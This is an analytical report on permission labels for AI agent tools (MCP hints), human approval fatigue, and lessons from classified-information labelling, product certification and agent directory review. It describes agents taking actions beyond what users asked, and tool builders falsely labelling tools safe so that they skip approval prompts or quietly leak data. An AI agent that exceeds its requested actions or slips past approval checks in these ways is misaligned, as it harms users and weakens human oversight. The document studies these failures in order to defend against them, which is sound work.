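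It is hard to establish whether people become that careless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks more often can be less safe, because a reviewer who gets only five requests will read them, but one who has already approved three hundred routine actions will probably approve a malicious one. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how quickly reviewers' attention falls.

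In the best recent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied each action. A second had an AI model review the actions. The third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

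The 35 people in the third group set four rules each and mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They faced 245 excessive actions, of which 148 (about 60%) went through, and they had personally approved 133 of those. The group that judged every action separately let through about 40%, or about 20 percentage points less.

This is good evidence that people approve many actions they didn't ask for, but it doesn't support the idea that more prompts make people less careful. The group that judged every action saw 18 prompts and did better than the group with standing rules, which saw an average of 10.9. Yan cautions that the designs differed in several ways, so the number of prompts may not explain the result. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions, especially in a simulation where they had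 nothing to lose.

Records of real incidents point more clearly to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had been auto-approved, in some cases because users had switched off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Incident reports omit the occasions when a prompt worked, so they can't provide a failure rate.

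*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval among practitioners may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. But a high approval rate isn't always a sign of neglect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to have switched from answering prompts to watching the work. That can be a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent whose edits are easy to undo, but it is less useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

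More informative approval prompts might help as much as fewer prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and some show only a question such as "Allow this action?". Users who can't tell what a call will do have little reason to spend time on a prompt, even if prompts are rare.

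### Are labels doing more harm by being believed or by being ignored?

At present, labels do more harm when applications ignore them than when applications rely on them. Of the 25 applications sampled, only Codex CLI and VS Code skip prompts because of a safe label. Even if both let through every destructive tool in the 5.4%, that would be about 0.4% of all pairs (2/25 × 5.4%), or about 0.8% using the 10.6% figure. By comparison, 60.7% of pairs run without approval, nearly all because the host never asks for it.

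In most of these cases, hosts ignore MCP's pessimistic default for missing labels rather than an accurate warning. Of the destructive tools, 70% have neither a destructive label nor confirmation on the server, and only about a fifth have the label but no confirmation.

The gap is probably smaller in practice than in these figures, because Codex CLI and VS Code have many users, and so do the closed-source applications that lower the unapproved share. The study also doesn't measure how often a malicious builder gets past a host by forging a label, because it assumes honest servers. But false-safe labels would have to be far more common, or concentrated on the tools people use most, to do as much harm as the missing approval steps.

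That would change if hosts asked for approval before calling any tool not labelled safe. Far fewer destructive calls would run unapproved, but every one that did would come from a tool falsely labelled safe.

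## How do classified systems assign and enforce labels?

One way to stop builders from passing off dangerous tools as safe is to have someone else choose the labels and the system enforce them. Military computers that hold secret documents do this through mandatory access control. A central authority sets the rules, the operating system applies them to every access, and neither users nor programs can waive them, even for files they created. On an ordinary computer, the owner of a file decides who may open it.

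An MCP hint describes what a program does, whereas a classification label describes how much harm would follow if the data reached the wrong people. Running programs also have labels, but these depend on the clearance of the user on whose behalf they run, and the program's author has no control over them.

### Levels and compartments

The standard model comes from MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) divides a computer into subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, which include files, data and stored programs. Every subject and object has a classification from a ranked list, such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, now usually called compartments. A user needs both the right level and the right compartments, so a Top Secret clearance doesn't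 entitle anyone to read about a project they don't work on.

A label is therefore a pair made up of a level L and a set of compartments K. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

(L₁, K₁) ≥ (L₂, K₂) if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂

This is only a partial order, because sometimes neither label dominates. With invented compartments called Harbour and Radar, neither (Secret, {Harbour}) nor (Confidential, {Radar}) dominates the other, because the first lacks the Radar compartment and the second has a lower level. Any two labels still have a lowest label that dominates both, which has the higher of their levels and all of their compartments. A document that combines material with these two labels therefore needs the label (Secret, {Harbour, Radar}). Any two labels also have a highest label that both dominate, so the order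 is a lattice. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* uses this structure to explain the whole family of such systems.

### No reading up, no writing down

The Bell-LaPadula model has two main rules. A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's ("no reading up"). A subject also may not write to an object with a lower label ("no writing down"), a rule called the *-property, or "star property".

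Bell's 1974 refinement of *Secure Computer Systems* gives each subject a current level, which can be lower than the user's clearance. The conditions then depend on the type of access:

| Access | Condition |
|---|---|
| Read | The subject's current label dominates the object's |
| Append (add data without seeing what is there) | The object's label dominates the subject's current label |
| Write (see and change) | The two labels are equal |

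Suppose an analyst starts a session at (Secret, {Harbour, Radar}) and opens a text editor. The editor requests read access to a tide table labelled (Confidential, {Harbour}). Secret is higher than Confidential, and the session's compartments include Harbour, so the system allows it. The editor then tries to append a line to the office newsletter, which is Confidential and has no compartments. This requires the newsletter's label to dominate the session's, but Confidential is lower than Secret, so the system refuses.

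The system refuses the write even if the line is about lunch, because it compares labels and doesn't examine the text. To write for the newsletter, the analyst has to start another session at Confidential with no compartments. The text editor can't read any Secret files in that session, so it can't leak their contents.

This restriction applies even though the analyst has a clearance, because the analyst didn't write the editor. If the editor contained hidden code that copied secrets into public files, the code would run with the analyst's full access, and the analyst would never notice. The rule against writing down therefore covers every ordinary program, since any of them might leak secrets. If such a system had labelled the user's notes Secret and the network unclassified, the version of `search_notes` that sends queries to an outside service would have failed, whatever its builder had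 declared.

The protection covers only the kinds of access the model includes. Sandhu notes that it doesn't extend to covert channels, which are ways of signalling through something not meant for messages. For example, a program with access to secrets could leak them by keeping the processor busy or idle in a pattern that another program detects through timing. Bell and LaPadula aimed only to prevent compromise inside the computer, which they described as only part of a total system, so their model doesn't stop an analyst from reading a Secret file and telling someone what it says.

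### Who may change a label during use?

These rules give little protection if labels can change freely while programs are running. The computer scientist John McLean made this point with an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever a subject asks for access, System Z lowers every label to the bottom level and grants the request. Every subject can then read everything, yet the system never breaks the rules against reading up and writing down, because all the labels are equal.

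McLean (1987) rejected the obvious reply that the model takes for granted the principle of tranquility, which forbids changing an object's level while it is in use. The version of the model written for Multics, an early multi-user operating system, doesn't mention tranquility, and one of its rules violates it. McLean found that understandable, because a model that never allowed such changes would be too restrictive to use. Documents become less sensitive, and someone has to be able to lower their labels.

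Real systems therefore need some programs that can break the rules, such as one that releases approved extracts from a secret report. Bell calls these "trustworthy subjects" and exempts them from the rule against writing to a lower classification level only if someone has shown that they won't cause the leaks the rule is meant to prevent. MCP's exception for trusted servers doesn't require anyone to show this.

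### Integrity turns the rules upside down

The Bell-LaPadula rules protect secrets but do little to protect data from damage. They let an unclassified program append meaningless data to a Top Secret file, because they allow data to move to a higher classification level.

Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), another MITRE report, addresses this by giving subjects and objects integrity levels, which express how far one can rely on them. The best known of its policies, strict integrity, reverses both rules:

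| | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| A subject may read an object if | the subject's level is at least as high | the object's level is at least as high |
| A subject may modify an object if | the object's level is at least as high | the subject's level is at least as high |
| What the rules prevent | Secrets flowing down | Unreliable data flowing up |

Under strict integrity, a high-integrity payroll program can't read a spreadsheet downloaded from the web, and a low-integrity web browser can't alter the payroll file. Biba also describes a more flexible "low-water mark" policy, which lets the payroll program read the spreadsheet but lowers the program to the spreadsheet's integrity level. The program can then no longer change the payroll file.

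A system that used one set of labels for both secrecy and integrity would be almost useless. To read or modify an object, a subject would need a level both at least as high and at least as low as the object's, so it could access only objects at exactly its own level. Systems that enforce both therefore keep separate labels for each.

Biba's rules, which mirror the secrecy rules, don't fully protect integrity. Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture notes point out that a program must read a secret before it can leak it, but it can introduce bad data without having read any bad data. For example, a payroll program with a rounding error can ruin the accounts while obeying all of Biba's rules. Labels can keep unreliable programs away from important data, but somebody still has to check that the programs allowed in are reliable.

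David Clark and David Wilson took up this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), using bookkeeping as their model. In their scheme, users can change important data, such as account balances, only by running programs that someone has certified to keep it consistent, for example by always debiting one account when they credit another. The system keeps and enforces a list of which users may run which programs on which data. Only someone with the authority to certify a program may change its entries in the list, and that person may not run the program. Otherwise a dishonest employee could approve a program that pays them money and then run it.

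A builder who publishes a notes server for others to install doesn't break this rule, because the users run it. The operator of a remote MCP server comes much closer to breaking it, because the same party declares what the tools do and runs the code. The rule doesn't require the certifier to be someone other than the program's author, so a company that wanted that protection would need to add it.

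### What did the 1985 criteria require?

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a standard for judging products, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, often called the Orange Book. The National Computer Security Center evaluated commercial computer systems against its requirements. The Center's *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* is part of a series that explains them. The criteria rank systems in four divisions, from D, the lowest, to A. Systems in division C let owners control access to their own files. Mandatory labels begin at class B1, the lowest in division B.

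A B1 system must keep a sensitivity label for every subject and storage object under its control, and must base its mandatory access decisions on those labels. When unlabelled data arrives, the system must request its level from an authorised user and be able to record the answer in an audit log. Exported data must carry its label unless it leaves through a device or channel reserved for a single level. Printed documents carry the label at the top and bottom of each page. Class B2 extends labelling to every system resource that outside subjects can reach, and requires the system to notify users at a terminal immediately when their session's level changes.

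B1 systems treat missing labels more strictly than MCP does in one respect. An MCP host is supposed to apply worst-case assumptions to an unlabelled tool and continue, whereas a B1 system has to get the label from a person who can be identified later.

The criteria also require labels to be accurate, but a computer can check only that they are consistent, for example that the label on a printout matches the one in its records. If an authorised user types "Confidential" for a document that ought to be Top Secret, a fully compliant system will protect it as Confidential. Proper protection therefore depends heavily on who chooses the label.

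(The Common Criteria, an international standard, later replaced the Orange Book, but the distinction between mandatory and discretionary control survived it.)

### Who may classify a document?

In the United States, most of the rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it in *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026). A replacement is under discussion. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Submits 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a year spent mainly on possible structural reforms. Nuclear weapons information has its own rules under the Atomic Energy Act.

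Under the order, only an original classification authority may make the first decision to classify something, which is called original classification. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates have this authority, and most of them can delegate it. Each delegation must be in writing and identify the official by name or position, and the official can't redelegate it except as the order allows. Agencies report the delegations to the oversight office. Everyone who holds the authority needs training every year, including on how to avoid classifying too much, and an agency must suspend the authority of anyone who misses it without a waiver.

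An authorised official can't classify whatever they like. The government must own, produce or control the information, and it must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in important infrastructure. The official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. The amount of damage determines the level:

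| Level | Expected effect of disclosure on national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

When there is significant doubt, the official must choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. MCP's defaults do the opposite and treat an unlabelled tool as higher risk. The difference makes sense because the order is meant to balance secrecy against the public's right to know what the government is doing, while nobody has a comparable interest in an unlabelled tool running without a prompt, except perhaps users who want to avoid the delay.

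The order also covers people who produce sensitive information but lack the authority to classify it, such as a contractor's engineer who discovers a flaw in a radar. They must protect the information as if it were classified and promptly send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority. Their provisional label stands until the agency decides, which it must do within 30 days.

A classified document must show its level, the classifier's identity, the agency, the reason for classifying it and when the classification ends. It must also show which portions are classified and at what level, so that a reader can quote an unclassified paragraph from a Secret report. The classifier normally sets an end date within ten years, or up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive longer. Only a few kinds of information, such as the identities of human intelligence sources, can be exempt from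 these limits from the start.

Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. The order therefore provides a way to label dangerous combinations, which MCP's four hints do not, but a person has to notice the combination first.

### Most labels are copies

Original decisions make up a tiny share of the total. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 of them, compared with 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. That is about 840 derivative decisions for every original one. (These are the latest figures, because the oversight office stopped publishing government-wide counts when the agencies' data proved too unreliable.)

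Derivative classification means putting already classified information into a new document and carrying its markings over. It doesn't require original classification authority. The people who do it must be trained every two years, identify themselves on the document and respect the original decision. If an analyst combines a Secret source classified until 2031 with a Confidential one classified until 2040, the new report is Secret as a whole and stays classified until 2040. This resembles the lattice rule for combined labels, except that people apply it by hand and it also covers dates.

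An analyst who has no source document to copy from can use a classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that need protection and gives the level and duration for each. A guide for a new ship might make its top speed Secret and its length unclassified. An official with authority over the subject must approve each guide personally and in writing. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than 2,000 guides in use when Obama signed the order, and called them the detailed operating instructions of the classification system.

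Few people hold the authority to classify, but a very large number apply labels. The system centralises decisions about types of information, which others then apply to individual documents. Even this is slow for some purposes. In August 2026, the US Air Force asked suppliers for AI-assisted classification software because its manual methods were delaying data sharing, according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*.

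### How can someone get a label changed?

The order expects people with access to classified information to challenge a label they think is too high or too low. Agencies must have a procedure for these challenges that provides an impartial reviewer and protects challengers from retaliation. A challenger who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, made up of senior officials from six parts of the government, including the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Archives.

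People outside the government can ask an agency to review specific information for declassification, and can also appeal to the panel. The panel's rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. Under the August 2026 notice, the rulings also set precedents, and agencies must update their guides to match, so one successful appeal can correct many future labels. Permanently valuable records lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies.

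The process works less well in practice. The oversight office's director writes in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 appeals are waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. An agency has a year to answer a request and 180 days to answer an internal appeal. Under the new procedures, the panel can send an overdue case back to the agency, which then gets the same amount of time again. That may clear the panel's docket, but a requester could wait more than two years for a first answer.

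### Agencies label their own material

The agency that produces a piece of intelligence typically classifies it, usually without a neutral expert to choose the label. The same agency also has the authority to declassify it, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. An official who labels a report on their own programme has an interest in the outcome, just as a tool builder does when labelling their own tool.

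To prevent misuse, the order prohibits classifying information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Officials are usually safer if they classify too much, so they are tempted to overstate sensitivity, unlike tool builders, who benefit from labels that make a tool look harmless.

The important differences from self-declaration lie in the rules that surround the person choosing the label:

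| | MCP hint | US classification marking |
|---|---|---|
| Who may choose it | Any builder | An official with written authority, or someone applying an official's decision |
| Criteria | Short definitions that builders read in different ways | Levels defined by damage, with guides for particular subjects |
| Who answers for it | Nobody in particular | A classifier whose identity is on the document |
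| Penalty for misuse | None in the protocol | From a reprimand to dismissal |
| Who can contest it | No formal procedure | Anyone with authorised access, with an appeal outside the agency |
| Effect | Each host decides | Binding on everyone who handles the data, and on computers with mandatory access control |

The penalties apply to negligence as well as deliberate abuse, and an agency must remove the classification authority of anyone who shows a pattern of errors. This matters because carelessness and confusion seem to cause most wrong labels in the app stores. Agencies must also regularly inspect samples of their own classification decisions and correct the mistakes they find. A platform for AI tools could copy several of these measures, such as named labellers and sample checks, without first finding a neutral labeller.

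Written criteria don't remove disagreement, though. According to the Knight Institute's article, the State Department often approves a document for release, and the CIA then insists on keeping it secret. Two agencies working under the same order can disagree about whether disclosure would cause damage, much as two careful builders can disagree about whether moving a note to the trash is "destructive".

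### An advisory label beside an enforced one

MCP's hints resemble the information labels in the compartmented mode workstation, which MITRE and the US Defense Intelligence Agency specified in the 1980s. The workstation let an analyst work with several compartments in different windows on the same screen. Each file and window had a sensitivity label, which controlled access under the mandatory rules, and an information label, which described how sensitive the contents actually were. The system did not use the information label when deciding whether to grant access.

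The designers wanted the additional label because enforced labels are often too high. Suppose an analyst in a Top Secret session types a memo about parking. The system can't tell that the memo contains nothing secret, so its sensitivity label is Top Secret. Its information label begins at the lowest level. If the analyst pastes in a Confidential paragraph, the information label rises, or "floats", to Confidential:

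new information label = lowest label that dominates both the old label and the source's label

The sensitivity label remains Top Secret throughout. The analyst, and anyone who later handles a printout, can see from the information label that the memo may need only Confidential markings. If the analyst then deletes the paragraph, the information label stays at Confidential until an authorised person lowers it by hand, because the system tracks only where data has gone. If nobody lowers them, information labels also creep upwards and become less useful as descriptions of the contents.

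Trusted Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of such a system, stopped supporting advisory information labels in version 7. Later versions kept a place for them in the label format but fixed the value at the lowest level, and the successor product's configuration file still had an unused section for them. Sun could remove these labels without weakening access control because no access decision depended on them.

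MCP hints are advisory, like the information labels on a compartmented mode workstation, but most MCP hosts don't pair them with an enforced label. A wrong information label could lead someone to mark a printout incorrectly, but it couldn't give a program access to a file. If a host relies on `readOnlyHint` and nothing else restricts the tool, a wrong hint can let the tool delete a file.

### Keeping the label attached to the data

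A label protects data only where systems can find it. Inside one computer, the operating system can track which label belongs to which file. When the file goes to another country's network, the label has to travel with it in a form that network can read.

The NATO standard STANAG 4774 defines a common format for confidentiality labels, including the policy a label follows, the classification and any further categories. Naming the policy matters because "Secret" can have different handling rules in different countries. A second standard, STANAG 4778, defines how to bind a label to data. A system can embed the label in the file, wrap both in a larger package, or keep the label separately with a reference to the file.

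A plain reference is easy to tamper with, since anyone who can edit it can attach a Top Secret file to an unclassified label. The standard also allows cryptographic binding. The sender computes a digital signature over both the label and the data, and the recipient's system checks it before deciding whether to let the file through. The check fails if someone has changed the label or the data, or moved the label to a different file.

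MCP doesn't bind a tool's hints to its code in this way. But as with signed software releases, a valid signature doesn't show that the label is right, because an official who misjudged the file's sensitivity can still produce one.

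## What does a central labelling authority cost?

Having a central authority choose the label removes the builder's temptation to understate the risk, but it has drawbacks. The authority tends to err towards caution, its decisions take time, someone has to pay for its staff, and its refusals can keep a useful product away from users. Two older systems offer evidence on these drawbacks, government classification and the certification of security products under the Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book.

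### How often do officials choose too high a label?

The best-known figure is an estimate by a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, who told Congress in 2004 that 50% of information might be overclassified, including documents marked Top Secret that should have been Secret. *Managing Sensitive Information*, a 2006 audit by the Government Accountability Office, includes the testimony. A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had already concluded in 1997 that the government kept too many secrets.

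Auditors who read the documents found many faulty markings but fewer levels that were clearly wrong. The inspectors general of 13 agencies, the government's internal auditors, carried out reviews in 2013 and 2016. Their joint council (CIGIE) summarised the results in its *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019). The most recent inspections are in the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)'s *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

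| Review | Documents | With any error | Level wrong or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, five Pentagon offices, 2006 | 111 | 83–84% | 26% questioned |
| Inspector general, Defense, 2013 | 220 | 70% | about 10% |
| Inspector general, Energy, 2013 | 231 | 65% | not given separately |
| Inspector general, Energy, 2016 | 232 | at least 66% | up to 7% |
| ISOO, five agencies, 2024 | 161 | 34% | not given separately |

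The auditors looked at different offices and counted different things, so these figures don't show a trend. GAO didn't choose its documents at random, and four of the five agencies that ISOO inspected mainly use other agencies' classified information.

GAO's 26% also counts questioned documents rather than proven errors. The offices responded about 17 of the 29 documents GAO questioned and had not responded about the other 12. In 13 of the 17, GAO had doubted whether all the classified information needed its label. The offices conceded that five of these contained information that was in fact unclassified and that one should have been Confidential instead of Secret. By their own admission, then, at least 5% of the sample was wrong.

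An audit can also miss overclassification if its scope is too narrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objects that the 2013 Defense review counted procedural faults when the real problem was how much the government chose to keep secret. If a classification guide makes a ship's top speed Secret, a document that repeats the speed and is marked "Secret" passes the audit, even if the speed is in the manufacturer's brochure. The 10% and 50% figures may therefore both be reasonable estimates of different things.

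The Department of Energy has the best record. According to the Center for Effective Government, the department's own reviews of 12,000 documents between 2000 and 2005 found only 20 misclassified. GAO's auditors linked this result to detailed guides and regular inspections. But the department's inspector general later found 17 "major" errors in 232 documents, a category that includes wrong declassification dates as well as classification levels that were too high. Good guides probably help, but an error rate of 20 in 12,000 seems too low to use for planning.

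Classification guides are often poor, though. ISOO examined nine in 2024 and found faults in eight. Two didn't give a level for each item of information, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. Since nearly all classification decisions copy an earlier one, a bad guide can produce thousands of bad labels. Copying from documents causes errors too. At the State Department, an employee who hadn't taken the mandatory training copied the classification of an old telegram onto a new one that contained nothing classified.

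Even clerical errors matter, because a reader who doesn't know who chose a label will find the label hard to challenge. Naming the labeller is one of the main advantages classification has over MCP's hints, but officials often get it wrong. At the Pentagon, 52% of the documents in the 2013 review had problems in the block that identifies the classifier and the authority for the decision.

### Why caution pays

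Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a document needs protection. Let *U* be the personal cost of leaving a real secret unprotected, and *O* the personal cost of classifying something harmless. An official who cares only about these costs will classify the document when

p > O / (O + U)

If *U* is 99 times *O*, the official classifies anything with more than a 1% chance of being sensitive. A tool builder has the opposite incentive. If a needless warning harms the builder 99 times as much as a missing one, the builder will declare a tool destructive only when more than 99% sure.

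There is good evidence that *O* is small. None of the 13 inspectors general found an agency that had rewarded anyone for accurate classification or punished anyone for a bad decision. Colleagues don't apply much pressure either. In a 2016 survey of 1,988 people who apply labels at the Pentagon, 83% knew that they were encouraged to challenge wrong labels, but only 135 (7%) had done so, even informally.

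The evidence that *U* is large comes mostly from the rules, which set criminal penalties for failing to protect secrets. The inspectors recorded no punishments for that either. Still, the Energy Department's auditors graded under-classification as a "critical" error and over-classification as only a "major" one, so an employee could conclude that under-classifying is the worse mistake.

Reviewers at a central labelling authority would probably behave more like the officials. If an agent deletes a customer database with a tool that a reviewer labelled safe, people will ask who approved the tool, but nobody will trace ten thousand unnecessary permission prompts back to that reviewer's overcautious labels.

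In the earlier example of 1,000 tools, builders gave safe labels to 20 destructive tools and 400 harmless ones, so 4.8% of the safe labels were false. If a cautious authority gave safe labels to only two destructive tools and 240 harmless ones, that share would drop to 0.8%. But 160 more harmless tools would trigger prompts, about nine for each false safe label avoided. This may be worthwhile for tools that touch a customer database, but for recipe collections the extra prompts would mostly train people to click "allow".

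### How long do people wait?

Changing a classification label can take many years. In fiscal year 2024 the government's appeals panel decided 14 declassification appeals, closed 44 others without a ruling and received 34 new ones. The queue of about 1,200 shrank by 24, and at that pace it would take about 50 years to clear. One of the 14 appeals, which had a 2014 case number, was for documents about US involvement in Laos in 1961. The panel released them in full.

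In all, the panel released 20 of the 33 documents it considered, released parts of six more and kept seven secret. These decisions show that many labels last longer than they should, though it doesn't follow that four in five were wrong from the start, since people choose what to appeal and secrets become less sensitive with age.

Introducing a new set of labels is slow as well. In 2010, a presidential order created a common system for marking sensitive but unclassified information. Agencies were due to have their policies in place by the end of 2020. Only half had done so by the end of fiscal year 2024, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish in December 2029. The pandemic caused some of the delay, as did a White House review that began in 2022, because many agencies slowed down to see what would replace the system.

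Product certification is faster but still takes months or years. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor writes a "security target", which states what the product's security features do. An accredited laboratory tests the product against those claims, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) examined the US version. Vendors needed about six months just to prepare the documents. In February 2006, 142 products were in evaluation and five to seven more entered each month, so the number in evaluation equalled about two years of new entries.

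Newer figures are similar. The EUCC, the European Union's own Common Criteria scheme, has issued certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bauer Group's company guide, *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)*, estimates that certification takes 12 to 24 months from the first draft of the security target. *Common Criteria EAL4+*, an advertisement by the testing laboratory CCLab, promises a fairly demanding evaluation within four months, but that covers only the laboratory's part of the work.

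Software keeps changing while it is being certified. Of 18 US agencies that had bought certified products, 10 told GAO that the certified versions weren't the latest ones. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reported a complaint from a manager at the network company Cisco that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. The delay would be worse for agent tools, because many servers change soon after their first release. A builder who had started a 12-to-24-month certification when MCP introduced its labels in March 2025 would have finished between March 2026 and March 2027.

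### What does it cost in money and staff?

The US government's classification system cost $14.98 billion in fiscal year 2014, up from $11.63 billion the year before, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Agencies made about 77.5 million derivative classification decisions and 46,800 original ones that year (Price, 2015, *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*). The average of about $190 per decision is a poor estimate of what a label costs, because the total includes protecting the secrets afterwards, and most of the 2014 increase went on securing the Pentagon's computer systems.

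Later totals are too erratic to use. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO can't tell whether the spending changed or only the accounting did.

Counts of decisions have the same problem. The National Security Agency's total fell from 12.5 million in 2002 to seven in 2003 because it stopped counting emails. The Navy sampled some of its commands and multiplied each count by 429 to cover the rest. One agency that ISOO inspected in 2024 had reported hundreds of classified documents, most of which were email replies and forwards.

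Staff numbers are more useful. In 2024, agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification and 649 checking their own classification programmes. They also had 1,661 officials with original classification authority, down from the 4,007 given in ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. Even 1,661 may be too many, since at one agency four people held the authority and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

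Bauer Group's estimates for evaluation, certification fees and drafting the security target total €70,000 to €265,000 per product. These are rough figures from a company guide, and they exclude the vendor's own engineering time and later re-evaluations. A bank or firewall maker can pay that, but someone who gives away a notes server for free can't.

### When vendors choose and pay their evaluators

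Common Criteria schemes limit the public cost by making vendors pay the laboratories. In the US scheme that GAO reviewed, the vendor could pick any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. A laboratory known for being slow or difficult may lose customers, and CCLab's four-month offer shows that laboratories compete on speed. TRUSTe's website seals had a similar weakness, since the sites that wanted a seal paid for it.

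The vendor also controls much of the test. It writes the security target, which sets out the claims against which the laboratory evaluates the product. If the laboratory finds a flaw in a feature, the vendor can remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and the product is certified with the flaw still there. Buyers can see the omission if they read the security target closely, but not if they only check the list of certified products. The EU scheme still lets vendors specify the requirements for their products.

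As safeguards, the laboratories need accreditation and undergo annual reviews, and in the United States a body managed by the National Security Agency checked their results. GAO didn't report any laboratory passing a product it should have failed. Evaluators found flaws in nearly all products, and an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said the process had improved how they developed software.

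However, nobody could say how much safer the certified products were. The scheme had no data on its effectiveness, partly because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with their customers. The government was also short of checkers. The scheme lost about ten in fiscal year 2005, and training a replacement took 12 to 24 months.

An authority for agent tools could avoid some of this by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common fund and publishing the flaws they find. It would still need to stop builders from leaving dangerous tools out of the evaluation, for example by treating every untested tool on a server as unlabelled.

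### What do the agent directories check?

Anthropic's connector directory is the nearest thing to a labelling authority for MCP, though Anthropic doesn't write the labels. Under Anthropic's submission rules, the builder connects a remote server to a portal, which reads the tool list, sorts the tools by whether the builder has marked them read-only, and flags any with missing labels. The builder fixes those on the server, confirms having run every tool, and accepts seven policy statements. (Servers that run on the user's own computer, like the notes server in the earlier examples, can enter the directory only as part of a plugin.)

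What happens next depends on the type of listing. Anthropic's review criteria describe two:

| | Community | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| How a server gets it | By default, after an automatic scan for policy compliance | Anthropic selects it from servers flagged as highly useful to Claude users |
| Does a person test every tool? | No | Yes |
| Who writes the hints? | The builder | The builder |
| How the tools run in Claude | The same | The same |

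The last row matters most for permissions. Depending on user and organisation settings, Claude can let read-only tools run without asking the user each time. The "Verified" label signals quality to users and doesn't change how the tools run. A Community server with a false `readOnlyHint: true` could therefore avoid approval prompts without anyone having tested it.

A Verified listing is better evidence, but the reviewers' functional test mainly shows that each tool works. Suppose the builder of `search_notes` offered it as a remote service. A reviewer with a test account could search for "Lisbon office", get the right passage and approve the tool, even if the server also sent the query to a third party. The test should be better at catching changes that show up in the account, such as a note deleted by a supposedly read-only tool.

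One of the rules for Anthropic's directory is worth copying because it makes tools easier to label correctly. The directory rejects tools that can either read or write depending on an argument, so builders have to split them. This removes cases where no single label fits every call, and reviewers can often spot a violation from the tool's definition alone.

The published criteria include no schedule for repeating either check. Builders promise to keep their descriptions accurate and respond to security problems, and Anthropic says it may remove connectors that perform badly. Neither measure would reliably catch a server that still works well but whose behaviour no longer matches its label.

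Anthropic seems to have relaxed its directory's standards because of the number of submissions. In an FAQ online in April 2026, it described the directory as a collection of servers "that Anthropic has reviewed" and warned that because of "overwhelming interest" it couldn't promise to answer every builder. By December, passing an automatic scan was enough for a server to be listed.

OpenAI also has plugin builders write their own labels. It rejects some plugins for incorrect labels, so its review must compare at least some labels with what the tools do. It is unknown how often either OpenAI or Anthropic catches a false label.

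### How many reviewers would the MCP registry need?

The official registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 in 39 days in the summer of 2026. That is about 195 a day, or roughly 71,000 a year if the pace continues. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* reports that the median server had eight tools, but a few very large servers raised the average to 14.

Nobody has published how long it takes to check a server's labels, so the table assumes three different review times. Half an hour is enough to compare the hints with the descriptions. Four hours is enough to spend 15 minutes running each of 14 tools, with half an hour for setup. Forty hours is enough for a specialist to read the code and its main libraries. The table also assumes that each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

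| Assumed hours per server | Reviewers for new servers | Person-years to check the existing 24,135 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| 4 | 178 | 60 |
| 40 | 1,779 | 603 |

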